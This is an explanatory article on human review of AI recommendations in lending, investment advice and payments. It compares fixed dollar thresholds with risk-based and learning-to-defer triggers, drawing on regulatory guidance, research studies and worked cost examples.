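# Mandatory Human Review of AI Recommendations in Lending, Investment Advice and Payments: The Case For and Against Fixed Dollar Thresholds

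## What human review of an AI recommendation is

Human review of an AI recommendation is a step in which a person examines what an AI system proposes and can approve, change or refuse it before it takes effect. Banks, investment advisers and payment firms all use human review for some decisions. For example, a loan officer signs a credit decision that software has drafted, a supervisor clears a portfolio before the client sees it, and a fraud analyst decides whether a suspicious payment may go through. Few firms can afford to have a person review every case, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to review. One common option is a fixed dollar threshold, such as requiring a person's approval at $10,000 or more. People disagree about whether a dollar threshold is a good trigger and what could replace it.

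Software has judged loans and payments for decades. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, trace the practice to the 1980s, when American Express used a program of hand-written if–then rules to help authorise credit. Neural networks that estimate the chance of fraud followed in the 1990s, but people still started the payments. AI agents, a newer development, plan and carry out actions themselves. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported using agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots. A recommendation already leaves time for review because somebody has to act on it, but a firm using an agent has to build in a pause.

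### A loan, a portfolio and a payment

Suppose a small business applies for an $80,000 loan. The lender's software gathers the business's accounts, bank statements and credit record, and a model uses them to estimate the chance of default. In some kinds of lending, the model's output determines whether the applicant gets credit. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It describes banks whose models approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans.

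The draft also describes AI that prepares the case for a human credit approver in business lending. At one medium-sized bank, an AI assistant extracts figures from the applicant's documents and writes up the credit case, which cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable. The extraction of figures was over 80% accurate, so almost one figure in five could be wrong. An approver who reads the write-up without checking the underlying accounts may pass those errors on. The approver can usually accept the proposal, ask for more documents, lower the amount, demand collateral or refuse. If the loan is made, the lender learns over months or years whether the decision was sound.

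Banks divide the work in a similar way when they set aside reserves for loans that may go bad. Lugo's Thomson Reuters report, *Banks are using AI to review loans*, quotes accounting advisers who see AI updating credit scores and collateral values while people decide the final figure. They say the main obstacle to giving AI more of this work is that a bank must be able to explain the figure to auditors and regulators.

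An investment recommendation starts with a questionnaire about income, goals and tolerance for loss. Software assigns the client a risk profile and proposes a portfolio, perhaps 70% shares and 30% bonds. If the firm employs human advisers, the adviser or a supervising principal (a senior employee responsible for the advisers' recommendations) can compare the proposal with the client's circumstances, change the mix, ask the client questions, or reject the proposal. A fully automated service, or robo-adviser, may have nobody to do this. Its staff chose the questionnaire and the available portfolios beforehand, and the client is the last person to approve the proposal. The software then rebalances the holdings as markets move, so the firm must also decide whether one approval covers all the later trades.

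Human reviewers may also use one AI system to help check another's work. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes wealth-management trials in Singapore in which AI agents read documents and produce structured assessments for compliance review.

Payments leave the least time for human review. A customer tells the bank to send $4,000 to a new payee, and a fraud model scores the instruction almost at once. If the score is low, the payment goes through. If it is high, the bank may refuse the payment or hold it for a fraud analyst, who looks at the amount, the payee, the account's usual pattern and why the model flagged it. The analyst can release the payment, refuse it or call the customer. All this has to happen before settlement, when the transfer becomes final.

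Davidovic and Tourpe divide a payment handled by an agent into three layers: forming the intent, authorising the payment, and settling it. They would limit AI's adaptive reasoning to the intent layer and run authorisation and settlement on fixed rules, because they see the main danger as an adaptive system making irreversible payments without proper checks. A person can therefore review the agent's mandate in advance ("buy this book when it comes out, at the best price") or the individual payment at authorisation. After settlement, the bank can only try to recover the money.

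The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, worked with banks and technology firms to design one such checkpoint. Their July 2026 framework is called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Fintech News Singapore, the software checks an AI agent's identity, its authority and the firm's risk thresholds before each action. It then executes the action, rejects it, sends it to a person, or lets it proceed with a flag for monitoring.

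People can also review the rules an AI proposes, rather than individual decisions. At one large bank described in the FSB's draft, an AI agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and analysts approve every rule before it goes live. The bank processes millions of payments a day, so one approval can affect many payments that no analyst sees. Its fraud losses over half a year were more than 20% lower than in the same period a year earlier, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the analysts' approval, the agent's work or changes in fraud itself.

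### Forms of human oversight

The FSB's draft lists six common forms of human oversight, several of them under names that the industry uses loosely.

| Form | What people do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or where necessary | A chatbot hands a frustrated customer to an employee |
| AI-in-the-loop | Keep control, with AI helping them to monitor | Staff respond to automated alerts |
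| Human-in-command | Set the system's autonomy and limits, and manage its overall effect | AI agents |
| Kill switch | Halt or constrain the system | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and put wrong outcomes right | A customer disputes a loan refusal |

A fixed dollar threshold is a kind of human-on-the-loop oversight, in which people intervene only in cases selected by dollar amount. In everyday use, "human in the loop" often means either this or human approval of every case. This ambiguity is a problem because a bank that reviews one payment in a thousand and a bank that reviews all of them can both claim to have a human in the loop.

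After-the-fact checks are different, and the FSB mentions them separately, as periodic spot checks on the output of generative AI (AI that writes text or makes images). A supervisor who samples last month's loan decisions may find that the model misreads the income of self-employed applicants, and can have it fixed. This does not help applicants who were already refused unless the bank reopens their cases.

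An appeal reopens an individual case, but only if someone complains. A refused borrower has a reason to complain, but a borrower who received a loan by mistake does not, and the victim of a scam usually finds out after the money has gone. Appeals therefore protect mostly against wrongful refusals. Some laws give customers a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions. Shutting down the system stops good and bad cases alike, which makes sense when one fault is causing errors in thousands of decisions at once, but makes very little sense when one loan looks odd.

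The FSB adds that in all of these forms, the people involved need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An employee who can approve a recommendation but not reject it does not review it in any useful sense.

### The two errors and who pays for them

A financial decision can be wrong by approving a bad case or rejecting a good one. An AI recommendation can contain either error, and a human reviewer can correct it or introduce a new one.

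In lending, letting a bad case through means making a loan the borrower cannot repay. The lender loses whatever it fails to recover, and the borrower ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record. When the lender turns down a sound applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss and may miss out on a car, a shop lease or a year of business growth. The lender loses only the profit on the loan, and it rarely learns of the mistake because a loan it never made has no repayment record.

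In investment advice, the client is the first to lose money on an unsuitable portfolio, often years later, when markets fall and the client has to sell. The firm pays if the client complains and wins. If a reviewer blocks a good recommendation, the client's money stays where it was, perhaps in cash, and no one's statement shows the missed return as a loss.

In payments, either the customer or one of the banks bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer, depending on the type of payment and the country's refund rules. Stopping a genuine transfer harms both the sender and the recipient. For example, a supplier may be paid late, or a house purchase may miss its completion date. The bank has to handle the resulting phone calls and sometimes loses customers.

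Reports of success often cover only one of the two errors. The FSB's draft describes a regional bank whose model identified over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad, at least three months in advance, but it does not say how many healthy borrowers the model also flagged. The 95% means little without that number, because a model that flagged every borrower would find all the bad loans.

### When review pays

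The trade-off fits into one line. Review of a case pays when

q × p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong. If 2 recommendations in 100 are wrong, p is 0.02. The catch rate, q, is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers stop or correct. If they catch 60 out of 100, q is 0.6. L is the loss if a wrong recommendation takes effect, minus any money the firm can recover. It might be $5,000. The cost of one review, c, includes both wages and delay. If the analyst's time costs $25 and the customer's wait costs $15, c is $40.

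With these numbers the left side is 0.6 × 0.02 × $5,000, or $60, which is more than the $40 cost of a review, so review saves money. In 1,000 cases, 20 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers catch 12 of them and save $60,000, and the reviews cost $40,000.

Solving for L gives the break-even loss, c ÷ (q × p), which here is about $3,333. A fixed dollar threshold works best when the loss equals the size of the transaction and q, p and c are the same for every case, because a firm can then calculate the right sum and send everything above it to a reviewer. If any of these conditions fails, the right threshold changes. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, the break-even loss doubles to about $6,667. Even a $50,000 payment, ten times the $5,000 in the first example, may not be worth reviewing. If it goes to a landlord whom the customer has paid every month for years, p may be only 0.001, and review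 is then worth 0.6 × 0.001 × $50,000, or $30, which is less than it costs.

In the formula, c should include the losses caused when reviewers stop recommendations that were right. If they wrongly stop 1% of the 980 correct cases in the example, at $500 each, the average cost of a review rises by about $5. The value of L depends on whose loss it measures. Suppose a wrongly approved loan costs the lender $6,000 and a wrongly refused one costs it $600 in profit. A lender that counts only its own money will value the review of approvals ten times as highly as the review of refusals, other things being equal, even if a refusal costs the applicant far more than $600. The firm or the legislator has to decide whose losses ought to count, because the formula does not determine this.

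### Four positions on the trigger

Supporters of fixed dollar thresholds want a person to approve every case at or above a set sum because, they argue, large errors do the most damage and anyone can check whether a firm followed the rule. Supporters of risk-based triggers would choose cases for review by combining the estimated chance of error, p, with its cost, L, so that a small but strange payment can outrank a large routine one. A third group wants review to depend on the type of decision, such as a loan refusal, whatever the sum, because some decisions affect people in ways that a dollar figure for L misses. A fourth group argues that, because q may be low and c high when people review decisions one by one, firms should instead put their effort into testing, monitoring and clear responsibility for the system as a whole. Some regulators lean that way. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop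 as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB put more weight on retaining overall accountability.

Few rules written for AI set a monetary threshold. The FSB's draft suggested human approval, or sign-off by two people, for an AI agent's transactions "above a certain value" but did not specify the value. Its final report, published in October 2026, called for risk-based triggers, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB's practices are voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. SAFR has no regulatory force either; Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it sets no supervisory expectations and does not indicate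 future ones.

The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, urged the FSB in July to stay with broad principles and objected to making its sound practices prescriptive (GFMA, 2026). Much of the evidence about dollar thresholds therefore comes from older rules, which legislators and regulators wrote with human staff and simpler software in mind, and from limits companies set for themselves.

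## The case for fixed dollar thresholds

A bank knows the exact amount of every payment, but it can only estimate the chance that its AI has made a mistake. Supporters of fixed dollar thresholds argue that a rule based on the amount still works when that estimate is badly wrong, which is when they think a firm most needs human review.

A fixed dollar threshold lets a firm tell its board, without using any model, how much a single unreviewed mistake could cost. If a payment firm sends every transfer of $10,000 or more to a reviewer, no unreviewed transfer can lose more than $9,999.99. The cap applies to one error at a time, so a hundred wrong transfers of $9,000 would still cost $900,000. Reviewers will also miss some of the large errors.

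Auditors can check compliance with a $10,000 threshold using a list of the month's transfers. For each transfer of $10,000 or more, they look for a reviewer's approval dated before the money left. If there isn't one, the firm broke the rule. To check a risk-based trigger, they would need the transfer's risk score at the time, the model version and the data used to calculate the score, and would still have to judge whether a low score was reasonable.

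Fixed dollar thresholds also make staffing easier to plan. If 200 transfers a day reach the threshold and each review takes ten minutes, the firm needs about 33 hours of reviewers' time a day, or roughly five people. That figure usually changes slowly as the business grows, whereas the number of cases above a risk score can jump the day after the firm retrains its model. Customers also gain some certainty, because someone paying $12,000 for a car can find out beforehand whether a person will review the payment.

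### When the chance of error is unknown

To apply the formula q × p × L > c, a bank needs a figure for p, the chance of error. Suppose a model estimates that a $50,000 payment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error. At a catch rate of 0.6, review is worth 0.6 × 0.0001 × $50,000, or $3. But if the true chance is 1 in 100, review is worth $300. If each review costs $40, the bank should skip it in the first case and require it in the second.

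The break-even error rate is c ÷ (q × L), which is about 0.13%, or 1 in 750, for the $50,000 payment and about 13% for a $500 payment. A bank would soon notice if 13% of its small payments were going wrong, but it could easily miss an error rate of 0.2% on large ones. Uncertainty about the error rate p therefore matters much more as the amount rises.

Past data reduces uncertainty about the error rate only slowly. To be 95% confident that errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a firm needs about 30,000 similar cases without an error. Few firms have that many large payments with known outcomes, and the model or the customers may change before a firm can collect them.

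Even modest doubt about its model can justify a bank's spending on review. Let w be the probability that the true error rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000. Review of the $50,000 payment is then worth $3 × (1 − w) + $300 × w, which exceeds its $40 cost once w is above about 12%. So a bank that sees a one-in-eight chance that its model is badly overconfident should have a person review the payment. For a $500 payment, review is worth only $3 even at the higher error rate.

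Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) faced this kind of uncertainty when they simulated fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, in *PixSim*. In the official data, customers contested 0.030% of all transfers, and banks accepted 0.0056% of all transfers as fraud. The true fraud rate could be between those figures or, because some victims never complain, above both.

Their risk score also failed without warning at first. Frauds were so rare in the training data that a standard software setting that ends training when results seem to level off stopped it too early in six runs out of ten. The resulting scores ranked a random fraud above a random genuine payment only 60% to 78% of the time, compared with about 95% after the team fixed the problem. In later tests, fixed cut-offs on the score stopped working when this figure fell below about 90%. Their work is evidence that a risk score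 can fail without warning, but the team did not test a cut-off based on the payment amount, so it doesn't show that a dollar threshold would have stopped more fraud.

### Shared errors and attackers

A model can make the same mistake many times. Suppose an update causes an AI agent to misread the account number on one supplier's new invoices. Every payment meant for that supplier now goes to the wrong account, but the model rates each one as routine because earlier payments to the supplier were fine. A risk-based trigger that relies on the same model would not send any of them to a human reviewer.

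A fixed threshold sends the largest of those payments to a person. If ten of them exceed it and reviewers catch each error with probability 0.6, the chance that they miss all ten is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. That estimate is optimistic, because an invoice that fools one reviewer may fool the next too. Once a reviewer finds the fault, the firm can stop the small payments as well. But the threshold doesn't help if all of the supplier's bills fall below it.

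In its 2026 response to the FSB, Better Markets, a US nonprofit that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, warned that firms using similar models trained on similar data can buy and sell in lockstep and make a market shock worse. Thresholds at each firm might slow some of the orders, but a reviewer at one firm cannot see what the others are doing. Better Markets therefore wants supervisors to monitor the whole sector as well.

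An attacker who has learned how the risk score works can create the same kind of blind spot deliberately. The attacker might send a few small payments to a new account, wait until the account looks familiar, and then move $50,000 to it from the victim's usual device at a normal hour. The model's estimate of p would be low because the attacker designed the payment to look safe.

Employees can also learn how a score works. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a lender that based its decisions on recorded data alone and rewarded loan officers for the volume they lent. Officers made repeated attempts at an application to get it over the cut-off, and when the lender changed the cut-off, they adjusted their behaviour to match. Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default.

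A thief can make a $50,000 transfer look routine but cannot hide its amount, which is all a fixed threshold depends on. The obvious way around a threshold is to split the transfer, but stealing $500,000 in payments below $10,000 takes at least 51 payments, each with some risk of discovery.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have a general theory of when to fix a requirement in advance. A rule states beforehand what people must do, while a standard leaves someone to judge afterward whether they did well enough. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard.

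In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that a rule costs more to create than a standard, because its writers have to work out the right answer before any case arises. A standard costs more to use, because each person it governs, and later each court, has to work out the answer again. Rules therefore tend to be cheaper when similar cases come up often.

In simplified terms, a fixed threshold is worth adopting when n × (s − e) > F. Here F is the one-off cost of working out the threshold, n is the number of cases, s is the saving per case from not having to make a judgment, and e is the average cost per case of sending safe cases to review or letting dangerous ones through. If F is $200,000, s is $3 and e is $1, the savings cover the initial cost after 100,000 cases. A firm handling a million payments a month reaches that number in about three days. A lender that makes 40 large property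 loans a year would need 2,500 years, so it should judge each loan on its merits.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a requirement if they can easily find out what it is before they act. A bank told to review payments of $10,000 or more knows in advance which payments to review, whereas a bank told to review "high-risk" payments may discover only after a loss that its examiner defines the term differently.

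The theory only partly supports dollar thresholds. Kaplow treated the timing of a decision and its complexity as separate questions, so a rule can be very complicated as long as somebody fixes it in advance. A risk score with a set cut-off is a rule in this sense, and a computer can apply it at almost no cost. Supporters of a plain dollar amount therefore need another reason to prefer it, and their best one is that anybody can check an amount, while checking a score takes a specialist and access to the model.

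### Where fixed sums already apply

Some of the fixed sums in older rules bring in a person, and others simply stop the transaction.

US bank appraisal rules come close to saying that software may value the collateral for small loans but a professional must value it for large ones. Before making many loans secured on property, banks must obtain an appraisal by a state-licensed or certified appraiser under uniform standards. For transactions at or below a set value, currently $400,000 for homes and $500,000 for commercial property, they may use an "evaluation" instead. Evaluations have fewer formal requirements, and banks may use automated valuation models to prepare them.

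In 2019, three federal bank regulators raised the home appraisal threshold from $250,000. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Real Estate Appraisals* (2019) estimated the effect using 2017 data on home loans that banks neither sold to the government-backed mortgage companies nor insured with a government agency. The share of loans exempt from appraisal would rise from 56% to 72%, and their share of the money lent from 20% to 35%. Appraisals would be required for the other 28% of loans, which made up 65% of the money lent. Supporters of thresholds want this concentration because it puts scarce professional time where most of the money is.

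The regulators had to show that the change would not threaten banks' safety. They pointed out that after the threshold rose from $100,000 to $250,000 in 1994, the rate of losses on home loans stayed much the same until the end of 2007. They blamed the later surge in losses mainly on weak lending standards. The Appraisal Foundation (2019), which sets standards for appraisers, condemned the new increase and said it would make lending less safe.

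The loss record raises doubts about human review. If losses stayed flat when more loans became exempt from appraisal, the appraisals may not have been preventing much loss. But lenders may have kept ordering them anyway. In a five-year review of large lenders, the regulators found appraisals on 74% of the home loans of $250,000 or less that the lenders kept on their books. The loss figures also combined loans of all sizes, so they can't establish whether the appraisals prevented losses. An appraisal is only part of human review, because the appraiser values the property but cannot approve or refuse the loan.

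Approval limits inside banks are a closer match. A loan officer may approve loans up to a certain size, and a more senior employee must decide on larger ones. Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, examined such a system at a multinational bank in Argentina, using the files of all 424 of its corporate borrowers in 1998. The bank's manual assigned each application to one of five approval levels before the loan officer gathered detailed information, so the officer could not influence the level. Larger requests tended to go to higher levels, as did unsecured or long-term loans and loans to companies with poor credit records or in volatile industries. Loan officers made the final decision on about 27% of the loans.

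Liberti and Mian measured how strongly the amount of credit approved depended on two scores, one based on audited accounts and the other on the loan officer's opinions of matters such as management quality. They compared borrowers who had the same loan officer and controlled for the factors in the bank's manual. Senior approvers gave more weight to the accounts and less to the officer's opinions. The change came abruptly at the third approval level, where many approvers worked in a different branch from the loan officer.

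The study found no systematic difference in later defaults between loans approved at high and low levels. This is weak evidence against review, because Argentina's 2001 economic crisis distorted the default figures, the bank had sent its harder cases to more senior approvers, and the files left out rejected applications, including any bad loans that senior staff refused. However, the study does show a drawback of review, as approvers further from the borrower make less use of what the loan officer learned by visiting the company. A large sum was only one of several triggers for review at this bank.

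Article 15 of the EU rules on algorithmic trading, in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires investment firms to set their own maximum order values and automatically block larger orders. A firm can override a block only after human review, in which its risk-management function verifies the order and a designated individual authorises it. The override must be temporary, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances.

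The same article requires the system to switch off after a preset number of automated executions of one strategy, until a designated employee turns it back on. This limit can stop a faulty program that sends thousands of orders too small to trigger a cap on single orders. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* also requires trading venues to set their own maximum order values.

ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, issued a briefing on such controls in February because national supervisors had been applying the rules differently. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, distinguishes mandatory hard blocks, which stop an order automatically, from strongly recommended soft blocks, which only alert the trader. A trader can dismiss a soft block, as happened in Citigroup's 2022 trading error.

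Brazil caps night-time Pix transfers without case-by-case review. Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB Nº 142, de 23 de setembro de 2021* (2021) limits the total an individual's account can send to other individuals between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. to R$1,000 (a little under $200 at the time). The cap applies separately to each payment scheme. Because it covers the night's total, ten transfers of R$100 use it up.

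Máximo, reporting for Agência Brasil in August 2021, attributed the cap to a rise in Pix-linked robberies and "lightning kidnappings," in which criminals briefly hold a person and force them to hand over money. The victim may send the money from their own phone with the correct password, which leaves a fraud model few signs of fraud to detect. A cap limits the loss even if nobody detects the crime.

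Customers can request a different limit or register accounts in advance that may receive larger sums. The bank must check that a higher limit suits the customer's risk profile, and an increase requested online cannot take effect for at least 24 hours. A kidnapper who wanted more than the cap would have to hold the victim for a day. The delay serves the same purpose as a reviewer elsewhere, at a much lower cost in wages.

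### Calls for more specific rules

In its response to the FSB, Better Markets objected that a voluntary "menu" of AI practices could end up endorsing whatever a firm already does. It asked national authorities to turn the practices into expectations that supervisors can enforce. For financial transactions by AI agents, especially those involving customers' money, it backed human approval, authorisation by two people, and hard limits on what an agent can do until the firm has shown it to be safe. Firms would have to justify giving full autonomy to an agent that handles customers' money.

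Better Markets supports hard limits and enforceable rules, mainly because an agent can do harm faster than people can step in or repair it. It also pointed to a gap in US supervision, where the banking regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI. But it named no dollar figure and wants the minimum oversight to depend on the importance and risk of each use of AI, so its support for hard limits is not an endorsement of dollar amounts as the trigger for review.

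Some companies already use payment size as one of several triggers for human review. In PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, executives from payment-technology suppliers listed it alongside unfamiliar activity and conflicting information as reasons to involve an employee. The limits they described are ones that companies choose for themselves, and the executives have a commercial interest in automation.

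### Is the number arbitrary?

Supporters can accept the usual objection, that nothing important changes between a payment of $9,999 and one of $10,000, and still argue that a threshold only has to be roughly right. With an error rate of 1%, a catch rate of 0.6 and a review cost of $40, the break-even loss is about $6,667. If the firm sets its threshold at $8,000, it forgoes at most $8 on any payment it should have reviewed. At $5,000, it wastes at most $10 on any review it should have skipped. A threshold of $50,000 would be a serious mistake, since the firm would forgo almost $260 on a payment just below it.

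A firm that doesn't know its error rate can still justify a dollar threshold by assuming an error rate that might go unnoticed and calculating the threshold from it. An assumed rate of 1% gives a threshold of $6,667, and 0.5% gives $13,333. An auditor who disagrees can dispute the assumed rate. A risk score also needs a cut-off, and someone has to explain why a score of 0.80 triggers review and 0.79 does not.

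The US regulators faced this objection when they raised the home appraisal threshold from $250,000 to $400,000. They estimated what a home sold for $250,000 in 1994 would have fetched in 2011, at the bottom of the housing market. Two price indices gave about $415,000 and $445,000, and the regulators chose $400,000 to be cautious. Two commenters complained that the original $250,000 was arbitrary or improper. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC replied that the $250,000 threshold had not endangered banks in practice. A good record shows that a threshold was not dangerously high, but it cannot show that another figure would have been worse.

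The objection is stronger when one threshold covers very different cases. The regulators estimated that the $400,000 threshold would exempt 72% of home loans overall but 91% of those in rural areas. They refused to vary it by region because multiple thresholds would add burden and complexity. A payment firm that uses a single threshold for all its customers similarly accepts uneven coverage to keep its rule simple.

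## The case for risk-based triggers

A bank with a $10,000 review threshold will check a $50,000 payment to a supplier its customer has paid for years, but not a $900 payment to a new payee. Suppose each review costs $12 and reviewers catch 60% of errors. If the supplier's payment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, reviewing it saves an average of 0.6 × 0.0001 × $50,000, or $3, which is $9 less than the review costs. If the payment to the new payee has a 5% chance of being wrong, reviewing it would save an average of 0.6 × 0.05 × $900, or $27, which is $15 more than the review would cost.

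Supporters of risk-based triggers want reviewers to spend their time where it prevents the most loss. They consider the amount only in combination with the chance of error. At these costs, review pays for itself when the chance of error times the loss (p × L) is more than $20. A $50,000 payment is therefore worth reviewing once its chance of error exceeds 0.04%, a $900 payment at about 2.2%, and a $200 payment at 10%.

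The difference adds up over a day's work. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments of four kinds.

| Payment | Number | Amount of each | Chance of error | Value of one review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, known payee | 200 | $50,000 | 0.01% | $3 |
| Large, new payee | 20 | $20,000 | 1% | $120 |
| Small, new payee | 200 | $900 | 5% | $27 |
| Small, known payee | 9,580 | $100 | 0.01% | Under 1 cent |

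A $10,000 threshold leads to 220 reviews, which cost $2,640 and prevent $3,000 of losses. If staff instead review the 220 payments to new payees, they prevent $7,800 of losses at the same cost. The gap is smaller in dollars but larger in proportion when staff have time for only 20 reviews. Reviewing the large payments to new payees then prevents $2,400 of losses, about nine times the roughly $270 prevented by reviewing 20 random payments above the threshold.

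Supporters of dollar thresholds point out that these results depend on estimates of p that may be badly wrong. Supporters of risk-based triggers reply that a single dollar threshold also relies on an estimate, that the chance of error is about the same for every payment, which a bank's own records may show to be false. A bank can know that payments to new payees are much riskier than payments to old ones without knowing either error rate precisely.

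### The reject option

Engineers had a theory for passing doubtful cases to people long before banks used AI agents. C. K. Chow set out the best rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper about pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters. The system estimates the probability of each possible answer and gives the most probable one if its probability is at least a threshold, 1 − t. Otherwise it "rejects" the case and leaves it to someone else. In a bank, a rejected payment would go to a reviewer.

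If a correct answer costs nothing, the cut-off t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. With a $12 review and a $600 error, t is 0.02, so the system should decide alone only when its answer is at least 98% likely to be correct. For a $60,000 error, the required probability rises to 99.98%. This is the same calculation as q × p × L > c with q set to 1, because Chow's rule assigns every rejected case the same cost, however well the person handles it.

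Under this rule, extra reviews also remove fewer errors as the cut-off falls. At a cut-off of 2%, the cases just short of review each have about a 2% chance of error, so sending another 1,000 of them to people removes about 20 errors from the automatic decisions. At a cut-off of 0.1%, another 1,000 reviews remove about one. Chow used this relationship to show that an operator can calculate the error rate of the automatic decisions from the share of cases sent to review at each cut-off, without waiting to learn which decisions were wrong.

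That works only if the probabilities are right. A score is calibrated if about 2% of the cases it rates at 2% turn out to be wrong. Banks can easily end up with uncalibrated scores. Because fraud is rare, a bank may train its model on every known fraud but only one genuine payment in 100. The ratio of frauds to genuine payments is then 100 times as high in the training data as in real life. A score of 50% from that model corresponds to a real chance of about 1%, and a score of 84% to about 5%.

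Inflated scores do little harm if the bank just reviews the highest-scoring payments, since the order stays the same. They do more harm when the bank multiplies them by payment amounts to estimate expected losses. A $2,000 payment with a 1% chance of fraud has an expected loss of $20, and a $900 payment with a 5% chance has one of $45. The uncorrected scores would give about $1,000 and $756, so the bank would review the wrong payment first. The bank can correct this inflation with simple arithmetic if it knows how it sampled the data. To correct other faults, it has to compare past scores with known outcomes in many cases.

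### Learning to defer

A payment that is hard for a model to judge may be just as hard for a fraud analyst. Chow's rule would still send it to the analyst, because the rule depends only on the model's uncertainty. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed training the model to account for the person who makes the later decision, an approach they called learning to defer. The aim is to pass on the cases that people handle better and keep the ones they would get wrong.

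Let h be the chance that the decision is still wrong after a person has looked at it. Review then pays when

L × (p − h) > c

For the $900 payment, p is 5%. If h is 2%, review is worth $900 × 0.03, or $27. That matches the earlier figure, because reviewers who catch 60% of the errors leave 2% of such payments wrong. If h is 4%, review is worth only $9, so the bank should skip it. If h is 6%, perhaps because analysts often mistake this kind of payment for fraud, review makes the decisions worse.

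*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats deferral as one more answer the model can give, so a fraud model would choose among "fraud", "genuine" and "ask a person". If all errors do equal damage and asking is free, the best rule is to ask whenever the person is more likely to be right than the model's most probable answer. A bank has to adjust the rule before using it, because a missed fraud and a blocked rent payment do different amounts of damage and analysts' time costs money.

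The bank also needs to know which kinds of cases its reviewers judge well. Its records contain their decisions only on the cases it chose to send them, usually one decision per case. If reviewers have never seen small payments to new payees, the bank has no direct evidence of how well they would judge those payments.

### Costs and limited staff

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) addressed several of these problems in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* with a method called deferral under cost and capacity constraints (DeCCaF). It first uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to make a mistake on a given case, which requires only one analyst's decision per past case. It then weights the two kinds of error by their costs. Finally, an optimisation program divides a batch of cases between the model and the analysts to minimise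 the total expected cost without giving anyone more cases than they can handle.

A bank can save more by assigning a batch of cases together than by giving each case in turn to the best available person. Suppose two analysts have time for one case each. The first would save $30 on case A or $25 on case B, while the second would save $28 on A or $5 on B. If the bank gives A to the first analyst, who is better at it, the second gets B and they save $35 in total. If the second analyst takes A and the first takes B, they save $53.

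The researchers tested DeCCaF on fraud-detection scenarios with different teams of nine analysts, each of whom could handle a limited number of cases. On average, it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% compared with the simpler methods they tested. But the analysts were simulated by a program, with error patterns the researchers had designed.

Members of the same group had built a public dataset for this kind of test, described in *FiFAR* (Financial Fraud Alert Review, 2023). It contains synthetic applications to open bank accounts and the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts, who differ in their biases and in which features of an application they consider. The group used it to compare methods in 300 scenarios with different staffing and costs. Synthetic analysts make such comparisons possible because researchers can obtain every analyst's decision on every case, which would be very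 expensive with real employees. But synthetic analysts don't tire at the end of a shift or start approving more cases because the queue is long.

The tests therefore support only the claim that a firm can use the same number of reviewers more effectively if it can predict where they make mistakes. They don't show how well a firm can predict this for real staff, and they didn't compare risk-based triggers with a dollar threshold. The cases were account applications with a cost for each type of error, not payments of different sizes. DeCCaF also allocates cases in batches, while payments arrive one at a time and need rules that account for the review queue.

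### Drift and attack

A well-calibrated score can become inaccurate even if the model doesn't change. When customers start paying in new ways or fraudsters move to a new kind of scam, a pattern that used to mean a 0.01% chance of error can come to mean 1%. Statisticians call this drift. AI agents add another source of it. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports a warning in the FSB's final guidance that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A bank's triggers may therefore be out of date within a few months of being calibrated.

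The usual defence is to review some low-scoring cases at random. Suppose the bank in the table reviews a random 100 of the payments its trigger would skip each day. This costs $1,200 a day, a quarter of the $4,800 in extra losses that the risk-based trigger prevents. If the error rate among the skipped payments jumps to 1%, reviewers who catch 60% of errors have more than a 98% chance of finding at least one error within a week.

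A smaller rise is harder to detect. If the error rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the bank has about a two in three chance of finding no errors in a week's sample. To be 95% sure of catching at least one, it would need about 5,000 random reviews, which would take 50 days and cost $60,000. The bank can sample large payments more heavily, since errors there cost more, but that moves it partway back to a dollar threshold.

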